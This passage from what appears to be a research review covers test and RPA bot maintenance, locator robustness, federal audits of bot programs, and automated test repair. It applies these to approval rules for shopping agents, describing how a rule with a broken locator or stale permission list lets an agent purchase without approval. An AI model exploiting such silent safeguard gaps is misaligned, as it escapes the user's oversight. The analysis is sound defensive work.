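The Saab measurements cover two weeks. Alégroth and Feldt (2017) studied longer-term use at the music company Spotify in *On the long-term use of visual gui testing in industrial practice*, interviewing five employees and holding two workshops. They collected no records of the hours spent on upkeep, so the study explains why upkeep became a burden but not how large it was.

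Spotify adopted the image-recognition tool Sikuli in 2011. Spotify's engineers would have preferred to build access points for tests into the application, but they had no resources to do so. Sikuli worked without such access points. It could also operate other companies' software, which mattered because many users logged in through Facebook.

Spotify's Sikuli tests rarely gave false results, but their images needed constant replacement. The application looked slightly different on each operating system, so one design change could require new images for every version. One employee recalled a time when all they did was update the images for the Facebook login. Another said of Facebook's changes, "we have no idea when and what they change". Upkeep was manageable for the desktop application, which changed less, but not for the mobile ones. Sikuli also worked poorly on phones and could not easily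 check song lists that varied. By one developer's quick count, the tests never covered more than about 10% of the application's functions.

Most projects eventually replaced Sikuli with what Spotify called the Test interface, a set of functions inside the application's own code. A test calls these functions to open a playlist or read a song's identifier, rather than looking for anything on the screen. If a developer changes a feature and breaks one of these functions, the program no longer compiles, so the developer learns of the problem before any test runs.

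The employees believed that the new tests cost less to maintain, but Spotify had also hired dedicated staff for each platform, which may explain some of the savings. The new tests no longer checked what users saw, and one employee remarked that they would not detect it if the whole display were upside down. Spotify also removed the test functions before each release, so the version it tested differed slightly from the one it released. The Test interface also could not operate Facebook, where maintenance had been hardest to plan.

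A company that builds a safeguard into its own online shop could use a similar method by making the function that places an order require approval, whatever the button looks like. Someone who writes rules for another company's website is in the same position as Spotify was with Facebook.

### Page objects

When tests do search for elements on the page, their authors can still reduce the number of repairs with page objects, the shared page descriptions mentioned earlier. For the login form from the beginning, one could look like this:

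```js
class LoginPage {
  constructor(page) { this.page = page; }
  async logIn(user, password) {
    await this.page.locator('#UID').fill(user);
    await this.page.locator('#PW').fill(password);
    await this.page.locator('#login').click();
  }
}
```

A test that logs in calls `logIn('John.Doe', '123456')` and contains no locators for the form. If `PW` becomes `PWD`, every test that logs in breaks, but the tester needs to correct only one line.

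Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Test Suites Maintainability with the Page Object Pattern*, measured the saving from page objects at eXact learning solutions, a small Italian company that makes software for online courses. They wrote the same 25 tests with and without page objects for one release of the company's main product. When the next release came out in 2012, all 25 tests broke in both versions. Two testers working as a pair repaired the page-object version in 43 minutes by changing 11 lines, and the other version in 124 minutes by changing 90 lines.

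Almost all of the 43 minutes went into the first few tests. The first test took 8 minutes longer with page objects than without, because the pair had to correct three page objects, but tests 5 to 15 then needed no work. A corrected line took about four minutes with page objects and under a minute and a half without, since most of the 90 corrections made without them were copies of earlier ones. Working out what had changed evidently took much longer than typing the correction.

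Page objects take time to write, though. In later controlled experiments, Leotta, Biagiola and colleagues found that the benefits did not make up for this extra work in small test suites (*A Family of Experiments to Assess the Impact of Page Object Pattern*, 2020). They estimated that writing tests with page objects would become more efficient once a suite was at least ten times as large.

The same arrangement could help with approval rules that fail silently. If a shop's tests and its approval rule read the purchase button's locator from one file, renaming the button would break the tests, and the tester's correction would also repair the rule. The rule would still be broken until the tests ran and the tester corrected the file. This works only for a company that controls both the tests and the rule.

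### Locator types and recorded tests

In *Comparing the Maintainability of Selenium WebDriver Test Suites Employing Different Locators*, Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues (2013) used the same product and the same two releases to compare types of locator. They made four versions of the 25 tests, all with page objects, and repaired one version a week.

| Locators | Repair time | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
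| Ids | 43 min | 9 |
| Ids, with link text for links | 36 min | 8 |
| XPath | 183 min | 96 |
| XPath, with link text for links | 135 min | 86 |

The XPath locators gave the full path from the root of the page. Ids did much better, even though the company's programming software generated them automatically and some changed when a developer added an element to the page. The advantage of link text is less certain because the pair repaired both versions with link text after the corresponding versions without it, so practice may explain part of the saving.

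In *Capture-Replay vs. Programmable Web Testing*, Leotta and colleagues compared recorded tests with tests written as programs. Two junior developers, working outside any company, wrote and repaired 196 tests in each form for six open-source applications. Recording the tests took 857 minutes in total, and programming them took 1,389. Repairs for one later major release took 604 minutes for the recorded tests and 401 for the programmed ones. The programmed tests used page objects, so a change to the login page of Claroline, an online course application, required only one correction in that suite. The same change required a correction to each of the 40 recorded tests.

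Dividing the extra writing time by the saving per release shows when programming pays off. For Claroline, this is

(239 − 161) / (94 − 46) ≈ 1.6 releases

The median for the six applications was about two releases, but for the bug tracker MantisBT it was eleven. Many MantisBT pages appeared in only one or two tests, so correcting their page objects avoided little repeated work.

The data on these tests also include a count of each type of locator used, which Colyer found missing from Hammoudi's figures. In the recorded suites, fewer than 2% of 459 id locators broke, compared with 12 to 20% of those that used names, link text or CSS, and 60% of 791 XPath locators. The testers chose ids wherever they existed, so the XPath locators may have pointed to less carefully built parts of the pages. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that Hammoudi found many attribute breakages mostly because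 attribute locators were common.

### How far these figures carry over

A more recent measurement comes from HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence and software company. In *Visual GUI testing in practice*, Garousi, Afzal and colleagues (2020) wrote 59 tests for a small contacts application in each of two image-recognition tools, then ran them on a later version. With one tool 59.1% of the tests broke, and with the other 47.8%. Repairs took 107 minutes with Sikuli and 26 with JAutomate, or 45% and 11% of the time spent writing the tests. Garousi and colleagues attribute the difference to code shared between the JAutomate tests. They could not measure repairs for the company's real ticketing system because they had no control over when it changed.

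The percentages are close to Saab's 45% and 10%, but this may be a coincidence, because the HAVELSAN figures compare two tools on one update and Saab's compare two jobs done with one tool. The large repair at Saab took almost two hours per script, while the Sikuli repair at HAVELSAN took less than two minutes per test. Most of that gap comes from the length of the tests, because the Saab scripts averaged 306 lines and the HAVELSAN tests about seven. A budget based on minutes per test could therefore be wrong by a factor of 60.

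These measurements don't give a reliable number of hours per year. Most cover a test suite through one or two updates, and the 60% from Siemens is a share of testing time, with no total hours given. The companies had also agreed to take part, and the researchers chose Siemens, Saab and Spotify partly because few others used image recognition. Companies that abandoned their tests after a few months would be unlikely to appear in such a sample. At Saab and eXact, researchers did part of the repair work themselves. The pair at Saab were an expert on the tool and an expert on the system, so a typical employee might need longer.

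The older times may also be too high for current tools. The 183 minutes at eXact reflect the use of full XPath paths, which Playwright's documentation now discourages and few of its users would write. Language models can suggest a new locator in seconds, which should shorten simple repairs. But scripts still break often, as the replays on live websites in 2024 and 2025 showed, and somebody still has to confirm that a repaired script does what its author meant. Faster suggestions also would not shorten the test runs that a repair requires. At Saab, one run took about four minutes on average and up to 19, and a repair could require several runs.

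## RPA bots in production: surveys, interviews and audits

An RPA bot that copies orders from a customer's website into an accounting program depends on two interfaces, and its owner may control neither. The customer can redesign the website without knowing that the bot exists, and the bot then works on real orders, not test data. Anyone who writes a safeguard for another company's website is in much the same position. In this respect bots are a closer precedent than browser tests, whose authors usually work alongside the people who change the pages. But bots, like tests, usually stop when a locator finds nothing, whereas an approval rule whose locator finds nothing lets the agent carry on.

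The evidence on RPA bots is weaker than the evidence on browser tests. Researchers have replayed hundreds of tests on later versions of the same application, but most of what they know about bots comes from asking the people who build or buy them. Government auditors have also checked whether agencies did the upkeep that their own rules required.

### What people who build bots report

In the summer of 2021, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024, *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation*) interviewed six consultants, after approaching about 20. The six had an average of 3.9 years' experience on RPA projects. Three of them called continual changes to the programs that bots operate a considerable challenge. One said that somebody has to correct the bot's code when the user interface changes, and considered a direct connection between systems more stable.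 Another warned that small changes to the HTML of an outside website can impair a bot, and that dealing with changes in the source data can take long enough to ruin the business case.

Kraus and colleagues conclude that every change to the surrounding systems requires an adjustment to the bot. For *Sustainability in Robotic Process Automation*, Daase, Pandey and colleagues reviewed 23 papers and interviewed three practitioners. They similarly write that a bot fails as soon as the interface of any program it uses changes. Both claims go too far, since some updates in Hammoudi's replays broke no tests. Daase and colleagues add that several bots may depend on one application, so a single fault there can stop them all.

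The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study that interviewed professionals from various companies about RPA in accounting. The study found that companies frequently underestimated the cost of bots, including maintenance, and often used them as a quick fix for problems in the underlying systems. In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, Mika Vainio-Mattila, co-founder of an RPA services firm, says that bots by nature require more maintenance than traditional IT.

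In all of these accounts, bots need more upkeep than their owners expect, partly because interfaces change. None of the accounts includes figures for how often a bot breaks or how many hours a repair takes. Many of the people quoted build or support bots for a living, so they know the work well but have no reason to understate the amount of it.

### Guidelines from four Dutch organizations

In 2020, a group of researchers published 11 guidelines for keeping this upkeep low. They arrived at them in four steps:

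1. They read 14 academic papers and 12 reports and web pages from RPA vendors and consultancies, which gave them 29 candidate guidelines.
2. They interviewed staff at Rabobank, a second bank that stayed anonymous, the postal company PostNL and the municipality of Rotterdam. The interviews confirmed 16 of the candidates and added 10 new ones, for a total of 39.
3. They turned the 39 into 52 statements and asked experts to rate them from 1 to 9, in two rounds with 16 and 9 responses. As a rule, a statement passed if more than 70% of the ratings fell within three neighboring points on the scale. Thirty guidelines remained.
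4. They kept the 11 that concern upkeep in organizations where departments build their own bots with support from a central team.

The ratings show how far the experts agreed with each other. Most of the experts were academics, whom the researchers chose for their publications on RPA. The researchers did not test whether bots that followed the guidelines needed fewer repairs than bots that did not.

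Only one of the 11 deals directly with changing interfaces. It advises organizations to arrange advance notice of updates from the suppliers of the software their bots use. The anonymous bank's suppliers had agreed to give it two months' notice of any change. But such arrangements were not always possible, and the exceptions were often external websites. The bank could ask for notice because it was a customer, whereas someone who writes safeguards for hundreds of online shops has no contract with most of them.

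Other guidelines help indirectly. One is to keep a library of shared modules, such as one for logging into the business software SAP. If the login screen changes, correcting the module repairs every bot that uses it, as with page objects in tests. Another is to ask software architects before building a bot, because they may prefer a permanent connection that doesn't use the screen. A third is for the central team to review each finished bot before it goes live. None of the 11 guidelines covers monitoring bots once they are live, although the researchers recommend it elsewhere and mention an organization that had over a thousand bots and staffed a control room around the clock.

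### Where the survey figures come from

Articles about RPA often say that 30 to 50% of projects fail. The figure goes back at least to *Get ready for robots* (2016), in which EY, a consulting firm that sells help with such projects, reports having seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY gives no sample, method or definition of failure. It also says that companies often call it in after a first attempt has failed, so its clients probably had more failures than most companies.

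Later sources have presented the figure as better established without adding evidence for it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) presents the same range as the result of "an EY study". Kraus and colleagues write that the literature indicates a failure rate of around 50%, citing two papers by Herm and co-authors. It is unclear whether that number also comes from EY, but it matches the top of EY's range.

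Even if the figure were right, we could learn little from it about interface changes. EY lists ten common problems in failed projects, such as choosing processes that are too complex or having no business case, but interface changes are not among them. The closest is failing to plan who will run the bots once they are live.

Three software vendors have paid for surveys that asked directly about breakage. Tricentis' *Study finds a significant impact of ineffective bot resiliency, uncontrolled shadow IT* (2020) presents a survey by Forrester Consulting, and QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms success in scaling RPA* gives that survey's sample size. The other two are Pega's *Survey* (2019) and a 2022 survey for Robocorp, summarized in IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*.

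| Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tricentis | 271 US decision-makers at firms with RPA | 45% of firms deal with breakage weekly or more often |
| Pega | 509 decision-makers in six countries, at firms with revenue of at least $100 million | 87% have some bot failures: 44% a small amount, 37% a moderate amount, 6% quite a large amount |
| Robocorp | RPA users, specifically IT teams; IDM gives no number | 69% have broken bots at least once a week |

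These results can't show how often a single bot breaks, because a firm with more bots will see more breakages:

breakages per week = number of bots / average weeks between one bot's breakages

The published Tricentis and Robocorp survey results do not take into account how many bots each firm runs. A firm with 50 bots that each break about once a year would give the same answers as a firm with five bots that each break every five weeks, because both have roughly one breakage a week. The rise from 45% to 69% is also no evidence of a trend, since the surveys asked different people and firms may have added bots in between.

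"Breakage" may also include failures unrelated to the interface, such as an expired password or a server fault. According to QA Financial, the Forrester report lists application changes and system issues as leading causes, but the article doesn't give the share of breakage due to each.

The survey results favor the sponsors' products. Tricentis sells automation that needs little scripting, and its survey found that firms with heavily scripted bots suffered more from breakage. Pega's technology chief called bots "band-aids" and recommended combining them with a broader kind of process automation, which Pega also sells. The answers may still be true, but vendors choose which questions to ask. Pega also published a less convenient result, that 67% of respondents found bots more effective than they had expected.

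Some survey figures get changed when they are repeated. TechHQ's *RPA investments could go down the drain without organization* gives 45% as the share of firms that suffer poor customer support because of breakage, but 45% was originally the share that deal with breakage weekly. The surveys are good evidence that breakage is a familiar problem for firms with bots, but they can't support a forecast for any particular bot.

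### What auditors found at two US agencies

Survey answers are also reliable only if decision-makers know what their bots are doing, and at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) they did not. Its central IT office reported that 14 bots were in production in March 2022, saving 13,644 working hours a year. For *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), HUD's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), asked the departments that were supposed to use the bots and found seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours. Of the other seven, departments had abandoned two without ever using them, three were finished but idle, and two ran as part of another bot's process.

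The IT office didn't know about the two abandoned bots, or that another bot was doing real work in an environment meant only for development and testing. The RPA software could keep a central log of every bot's runs and errors but wasn't storing one, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor who ran the system knew this. HUD's rules contained no procedure for requesting a change to a bot and no specific procedure for monitoring bots in operation. Two employees managed the program alongside other duties. After HUD stopped funding its main RPA contract in March 2022, its own staff could not properly maintain bots that stopped working or needed changes.

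The cost calculation also left out upkeep. HUD spent at least $408,238 on a bot that it expected to save 316 hours a year. HUD OIG calculates a cost of about $250 for each hour saved over five years, counting only development. Organizations in Pega's survey expected their bots to last about three years, which would raise the cost to about $430 an hour, still excluding repairs.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, had a much larger program, with 119 active bots in December 2022. Its security policy required three kinds of checks on them. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) describes what became of each:

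| Check | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot reads, writes or moves more data than authorized | GSA never developed it |
| Weekly review of activity logs by the people who run the bots | Find errors in a bot's logic or processing | These people never got access to the logs |
| Annual review of each bot | Decide whether the bot may continue | GSA did not complete the reviews |

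Program managers told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, a few months after the audit began, GSA published a new version of the policy without any of the three checks. They had existed on paper for almost three years, since the previous version of March 2020. GSA replied that its changes ensured bots operated securely. It deleted the checks without first assessing which ones its bots needed, although there is a case for deleting a rule that nobody can follow, because it gives false confidence. GSA OIG's listing shows four of the seven recommendations as open, including one for such an assessment.

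Other audits fit this pattern. In November 2023, GSA OIG found that GSA had no reliable basis for claiming that bots saved 240,000 hours a year, because it had not checked the savings with the bots' users. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* later concluded that GSA had dealt with the problem. After the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) published *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized* (2020), the IRS agreed to set up a life-cycle process designed for RPA and to involve more of the people affected in governing it.

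None of these auditors measured how often interface changes broke bots. They looked at a few programs, and inspectors report faults more readily than successes. The two agencies' cases show that people can stop carrying out checks, or never start, without anyone noticing for years. The same could happen with a monthly check of an agent's approval rules, because neither a skipped check nor a rule that has stopped working raises an alarm.

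### Stopped work and wrong work

When a bot stops, employees must do its work by hand until somebody repairs it. In the Forrester survey, the repair usually took a day. In Robocorp's survey, 41% of respondents said a repair took more than five hours. The delay can be expensive, and the interview study in accounting found that employees who rely on a bot may forget how to do the task themselves. But the records stay correct, and the missing work is easy to see.

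A bot that selects the wrong element and carries on does more lasting damage than one that stops. Suppose a bot enters 400 customer records a day, and an update to the form makes it type each company's name into the nickname field. If somebody notices after five working days, 2,000 records need correcting. After a year, about 100,000 do, and other programs may already have used them.

None of the surveys, interview studies and audits described here documents a changed screen causing a bot to enter wrong data, or names a service that stopped because a screen changed. The closest case is a HUD bot whose user reported inaccurate results and was considering going back to manual work. HUD OIG doesn't give the cause, which could just as well have been a mistake in the original programming.

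The lack of published reports is weak evidence that such errors are rare. A company that finds wrong entries in its records can correct them and has little reason to publicize them. HUD would have had trouble investigating such errors because it kept no central logs. Surveys can miss them too, because respondents can report only the broken bots they know about, and those are mostly bots that stopped.

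GSA's controls illustrate how hard it is to catch a bot doing the wrong work. GSA OIG warned that a bot could overwrite thousands of records before anybody noticed. GSA objected that its controls don't let a bot delete or overwrite data unless somebody programmed it to. But a bot that fills in forms is programmed to write, and after a redesign it may write to the wrong field. Baseline monitoring would probably have missed this too, since the bot would still write the same amount of data. An activity log might show only that every step succeeded. To find the error, somebody has to compare the finished records with the source, for example by checking 20 of them each day.

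The same applies to agents. Comparing the log of approval requests with the user's card statement can reveal purchases that never triggered the approval rule, which the log alone can't show.

### Who has to tell whom

Interface changes are easiest to deal with before they happen. The Forrester report recommends identifying pending application upgrades, and EY wants IT departments to help manage changes to automated processes. Both measures require the people who change an application to know which bots use it.

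At GSA, an application's staff often could not have learned from its security plan that bots were using it. GSA policy had required each plan to cover those bots since November 2019, according to the change record in the agency's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023). Auditors picked 20 bots and read the security plans of the 16 applications those bots used. None of the plans described the bots' access as the policy required, and seven didn't mention bots at all. The security manager for the RPA systems said that updating the plans was beyond the RPA managers' responsibilities, resources and authority, and that the applications' own staff should do it at their discretion. GSA reduced the requirement to a suggestion, then promised after the audit to restore it.

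This happened within a single agency, where both groups answered to the same leadership. Coordination is even harder between companies, because an online shop has no list of the outsiders whose safeguards depend on its purchase button and no obvious reason to keep one.

The British National Health Service's guide *Sustaining RPA*, last updated in May 2026, treats ownership as one of the first questions to settle. It describes three arrangements: one central team for all bots, a central team linked to departmental teams, or separate teams in each department. A single central team makes it easier to standardize support but may be slower to deploy bots, while separate teams are closer to the work but may follow different standards. The guide also recommends a support plan with agreed service levels, and a design document that describes each bot's work click by click. It gives no instructions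 for handling screen changes, but the design document, if kept up to date, would let someone who hears of a coming change work out which bots it affects.

Different people can be responsible for supporting a bot after it goes live. One practitioner described three arrangements at their own firm to Daase and colleagues. For some bots, a support team tried to resolve immediate problems before passing them to the developers. For others, the firm had trained the client's staff to do this, and for the rest, the firm was itself responsible for support. It also shared weekly and monthly reports of the bots' successes and exceptions.

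An exception is a case that a bot can't complete, such as an invoice without a customer number. Many organizations collect exceptions in a queue for employees to handle. EY advises companies to plan for this from the start by automating about 70% of a process and leaving the most valuable 30% to people. A queue works well for scattered problems, but an interface change can affect every case at once. If a bot normally handles 500 invoices a day and passes 3% to people, they receive 15. When a changed screen stops the bot, they receive all 500, which is about 42 hours of work at five minutes each, though the sudden increase also makes the breakage obvious.

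Work that the bot does incorrectly never reaches the queue, because the bot treats it as finished. An agent's operator could send actions that a safeguard blocks to a similar queue, and would learn fairly quickly if a list of permitted controls had gone out of date. But the queue would not show purchases that a broken approval rule had missed.

GSA had retired 24 bots by December 2022 but had no process for removing the access of the people who had run or built them. Of the 56 people assigned to run these bots, the auditors found that 55 had kept their access for more than 14 days after the bot's retirement. GSA objected, with some justification, that its policy required only notification within 14 days, not removal. But seven people had kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that handled sensitive personal data, and GSA had not removed the developers' access to any of the retired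 bots.

Old entries on an agent's list of permitted controls could cause similar trouble. If a shop removes its voucher page, the entry for that page's "Apply" button matches nothing and seems harmless. But if the shop later gives the same id to a button that starts a subscription, the entry permits the agent to click it.

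## Trials of sturdier locators and self-repairing scripts

Owners of bots and tests can reduce repair work by writing locators that survive more changes, or by letting software replace a locator once it stops working. Researchers have tried both approaches on real applications and measured large improvements. But some of the sturdier methods often return the wrong element when they fail, whereas an ordinary locator usually returns nothing.

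### Test hooks

The simplest remedy needs the help of the site's developers. They add a test hook to the element:

```html
<button id="checkout-submit" data-testid="place-order">Complete purchase</button>
```

A script that searches for `data-testid="place-order"` keeps working when the id, the label or the layout changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers add a test attribute like this one to every control, and that testers check for these attributes before automating a website on a large scale. Some websites generate new ids automatically and have no test attributes, so testers have to rely on positions and other fragile clues.

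The trials below don't measure hooks separately, so their error rate can't be compared with those of the other methods. Ids are the closest comparison, and in one set of recorded tests, fewer than 2% of id locators broke. A hook should do about as well if developers protect it, but on live websites, ordinary updates changed hooks too. A hook can also end up on the wrong control. If a developer copies the purchase button's code to make a gift-card button and forgets to change the attribute, both buttons have the same hook.

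### Short paths and voting

Where a page has no hook, an algorithm can look for a path to the target element that depends on as little of the page as possible. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues describe one such algorithm, ROBULA+, in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*. It starts with `//*`, which matches every element on the page, and adds conditions until only the target matches. It prefers attributes that tend to stay the same, ignores those that tend to change, and can use an element's text.

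Their example is a table of personal details with rows for name, surname and mobile number. Five methods produce different locators for the number:

| Method | What its locator selects |
|---|---|
| Full path | The second cell of the third row, reached from the root of the page |
| Path from an id | The same cell, reached from whichever element has the table's id |
| Selenium IDE | The same cell, reached from a table with that id |
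| Montoto | A table cell whose text is exactly the phone number |
| ROBULA+ | Any element whose text includes the phone number |

In the next version, the developers insert a "Gender" row above the number. The first three locators now return "Male", and the last two still return the number. But those two would fail if the number changed, and locators like them couldn't read an order total, which varies between orders.

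Because different locators survive different changes, Leotta and colleagues combine all five in a vote. Each locator *l* has a weight *w*, an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The vote for an element *e* is

v(*e*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *w*ₗ)

where the product covers every locator that returns *e* and nothing else. If all weights are 0.5, "Male" gets 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, the phone number gets 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the wrong element wins. With weights of 0.25 for the full path, 0.5 for the path from an id and 0.9 for the others, "Male" gets 0.9625 and the number wins with 0.99. The margin is narrow because the formula treats the locators' errors as independent, while these three locators fail for the same reason. All of them count table rows.

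Leotta and colleagues tested the methods on 675 elements from six open-source applications, each with one later release. ROBULA+ failed to find the right element in 78 cases (12%) and weighted voting in 55 (8%). In 46 cases, none of the five locators was right, so even a perfect choice among them would have failed.

The vote returned nothing in 30 of the 55 failures and the wrong element in the other 25. Wrong elements made up 45% of these failures, compared with about 5% of the breakages in the test suites that Stocco and colleagues replayed. The samples differ, but the voting rule is a likely reason for the gap. A vote returns nothing only if none of the five locators points to a single element, so one wrong locator can be enough to return the wrong element.

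After each vote, the software also replaces the locators that disagreed with the result. Of its 914 replacements, 848 were correct and 66 were wrong. Seven of the wrong ones overwrote a locator that still worked. According to the published counts, all 66 belonged to the 25 elements that the vote had misidentified. After the repair, all five locators for each of these elements pointed to the same wrong element, which removed the disagreement that might have alerted a tester.

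### Scoring by similarity

A vote uses a locator only if it points to exactly one element, which wastes clues such as a label that has changed slightly. Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, present a method called Similo that uses partial matches. It stores 14 properties of the target, including its tag, id, text, position and size, and compares them with those of every candidate on the new page:

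score(*t*, *c*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ(*t*, *c*)

Here *t* is the stored target, *c* is a candidate, and *s*ᵢ is the similarity of property *i*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Ids must match exactly, but similarly spelled texts get partial credit. Location similarity falls from 1 at the old position to 0 at 100 pixels away. Nass and colleagues gave a weight of 1.5 to properties they expected to be stable or informative, such as ids and visible text, and 0.5 to the others. Similo selects the candidate with the highest score.

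Suppose Similo has to find the invented shop's purchase button after its label changes from "Buy now" to "Complete purchase". The new page also has a "Buy now" button for an extended warranty. With five of the 14 properties and invented similarities, the scores could be:

| Property | Weight | "Complete purchase" | "Buy now" (warranty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Id | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
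| Visible text | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Text nearby | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Location | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **3.5** | **3.3** |

The correct button scores highest, mainly because the order total and delivery address are still next to it. If the redesign had also moved it by more than 100 pixels, its score would have dropped to 3.0 and the warranty button would have scored higher.

Nass and colleagues describe a real mistake of this kind on the shopping site AliExpress, which shortened the label of its "Home & Garden" link to "Home". In a simplified calculation with four properties, the right link scored 3.12 and the wrong one, "Home Improvement", scored 3.21. The right link's position was slightly more similar to the original, but "Home Improvement" shared more letters with the old label.

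The main trial compared the late-2020 homepages of 40 of the most popular websites in the United States with archived versions one to five years older. The table shows how often each method failed on these homepages, alongside the results from the six open-source applications.

| Method | Six applications (675 elements) | 40 homepages (598 elements) |
|---|---|---|
| Full path | 67% | 79% |
| Path from an id | 49% | 59% |
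| Montoto | 22% | 46% |
| Selenium IDE | 16% | 47% |
| ROBULA+ | 12% | 35% |
| Weighted voting | 8% | not tested |
| Perfect choice among the five locators above | 7% | 24% |
| Similo | not tested | 12% |

Similo failed half as often as always picking the best of the five locators would have, and no vote among those locators could beat that. It took about three milliseconds per element. ROBULA+ failed almost three times as often on the homepages as in the applications, so results from open-source software may greatly overstate how well locators would work for a commercial shop.

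Similo returns an element whenever the page has one, unless its user sets a minimum score, so its 72 failures were presumably all wrong matches. It can also match the wrong element when the interface hasn't changed. If a script looks for a button that hasn't loaded yet, an ordinary locator finds nothing and the script can wait, but Similo may pick another button that is already there.

Both trials used only elements present in both the old and new versions, so neither measured what happens when the target is missing. For an approval rule, the target is usually missing, because most pages of a shop have no purchase button. Without a minimum score, Similo would identify a "purchase button" on every page, and the user would get pointless approval requests. But a minimum is hard to set. In the example, the right button scored only 3.5 out of a possible 6.5, so a minimum of 4 would reject it.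 A minimum of 3 would accept the warranty button whenever the right one was missing or slow to load.

Some of Similo's errors come from nested page elements. A visible button may be a link containing two pieces of text, and clicking any of the three does the same thing. *Robust web element identification for evolving applications by considering visual overlaps* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that groups elements covering almost the same area of the screen, then uses the best match within each group for each property. On 1,163 pairs of elements from popular websites, this raised accuracy from 83.8% to 94.7%.

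### Repair by comparing versions

The methods so far try to find the element before anything has gone wrong. WATER, a tool from 2011, starts when a test that worked on one version of an application breaks on the next. Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, in *WATERFALL*, describe its procedure:

1. It runs the test on both versions and records what happens.
2. It compares the two versions and makes a list of possible repairs, such as a new locator for an element with similar attributes.
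3. It runs the test with each possible repair and keeps the ones that let the test finish.
4. It shows these to the developer, with the most likely ones first.

WATER does poorly when the versions are far apart. In one example, the developers first change the class and value of a username field, then change its name in a later version. WATER can recognize the field between neighbouring versions, but not between the first release and the last, because all three attributes have changed. WATERFALL solves this by applying WATER to each intermediate version in turn.

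In seven open-source applications, WATER alone correctly repaired 1,431 of 4,948 locator breakages (29%), while WATERFALL repaired 4,420 (89%). The ratio is more reliable than the counts, because the paper also reports 717 locator breakages for these applications and doesn't explain the difference. With WATERFALL, developers would still have had to make 1,322 repairs by hand, including some in the intermediate versions, compared with 3,517 with WATER alone.

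Someone who maintains a safeguard for another company's website can't see the site's intermediate versions but can save a copy of its checkout page every day. If the results carry over, software that compares each copy with the previous day's would recognize a changed button more reliably than software that compares copies made six months apart.

Hammoudi and colleagues warn that a repaired test may run to the end but exercise a different part of the application than intended. In such a false repair, the script runs again but no longer does or checks the right thing. The researchers therefore inspected the repaired tests by hand and counted a repair as correct only if the test still served its original purpose.

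WATER compares elements one at a time, while *Erratum* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) matches the whole old page with the whole new one. If a menu link has changed beyond recognition but the menu is easy to identify, Erratum uses the menu to find the link. It was 67% more accurate than WATER on average in a test on more than 83,000 locators from over 650 websites. Some of the page changes were real, and the researchers generated others at random. They intended the method for RPA bots as well as tests, but they measured only whether it found the right elements, not whether bots then did their work correctly.

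### Repair by comparing pictures

Vista, the tool by Stocco and colleagues, stores pictures while a test still works, then checks each step against them when the test runs on the new version. If a step's locator finds nothing, Vista searches the page for the stored picture, then the pages one click away. If it still can't find the picture, it suggests deleting the step.

The test continues only after the tester accepts the suggestion, rejects it or enters a different repair. The researchers compared Vista with their own version of WATER on the 733 breakages from their replays, and judged the first suggestion for each breakage by hand.

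| What had happened | Breakages | Repaired by WATER | Repaired by Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locator found nothing; element still on the page | 649 | 406 | 542 |
| Locator found nothing; element on a neighbouring page | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| Locator found nothing; element gone | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| Locator found the wrong element | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 733 | 420 (57%) | 592 (81%) |

WATER's 57% success rate is about twice its rate in the WATERFALL trial. The difference may be partly because Stocco and colleagues compared each release with the next, while Hammoudi and colleagues skipped the versions in between.

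Vista's clearest advantage over WATER is in correcting mis-selections, where a locator picks the wrong element. Vista corrected 25 of the 30 in the table, while WATER corrected none because its own search results included the wrong element. A second description of the target therefore helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

Vista worked less well when an element had been removed. In 7 of 21 such cases, it suggested using an element from a neighbouring page instead of deleting the step. A tester could reject the suggestion, but a program running without a tester would have clicked the wrong control. The trial also doesn't show how often Vista wrongly flags working steps, because the researchers ran it only on broken tests.

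Vista, which locates elements by their picture, can miss an element whose appearance has changed. It requires at least 70% of the distinctive points in the old picture to match the new page, so it would probably miss a button that changes from "Buy now" to "Complete purchase". In three cases in Claroline, an online course application, WATER found a button that Vista missed, because the developers had redrawn the button but kept its attributes.

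### A language model as the repairer

The language-model trial by Zhang and colleagues used the 98 tests that had broken again within six months of their repair. For each one, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the test's code, the error message and the line that had failed. They also gave it a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements and a list of what was in the boxes. Unlike WATER and Vista, o3 received nothing from the old version of the website. It could propose up to five repairs.

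According to the paper's text, o3 repaired 81 of the 98 tests (82.7%), although the results by cause add up to 80. It repaired 46 of the 50 tests broken by incidental interface updates, 19 of the 24 broken by fragile locators, 10 of the 12 broken by changes to the site's workflow, and all 5 broken by outdated test data. It repaired none of the other seven, whose causes included bad timing and unexpected pop-ups.

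Zhang and colleagues counted a test as repaired if any of the five proposals got past the step that had failed. This standard is generous because five independent proposals, each with only a 30% chance of getting past the step, would include at least one success in 83% of cases (1 − 0.7⁵). Proposals from one model are probably similar, so the true rate for a single proposal is likely higher than 30%, but the published figure doesn't show how often the first proposal would have worked.

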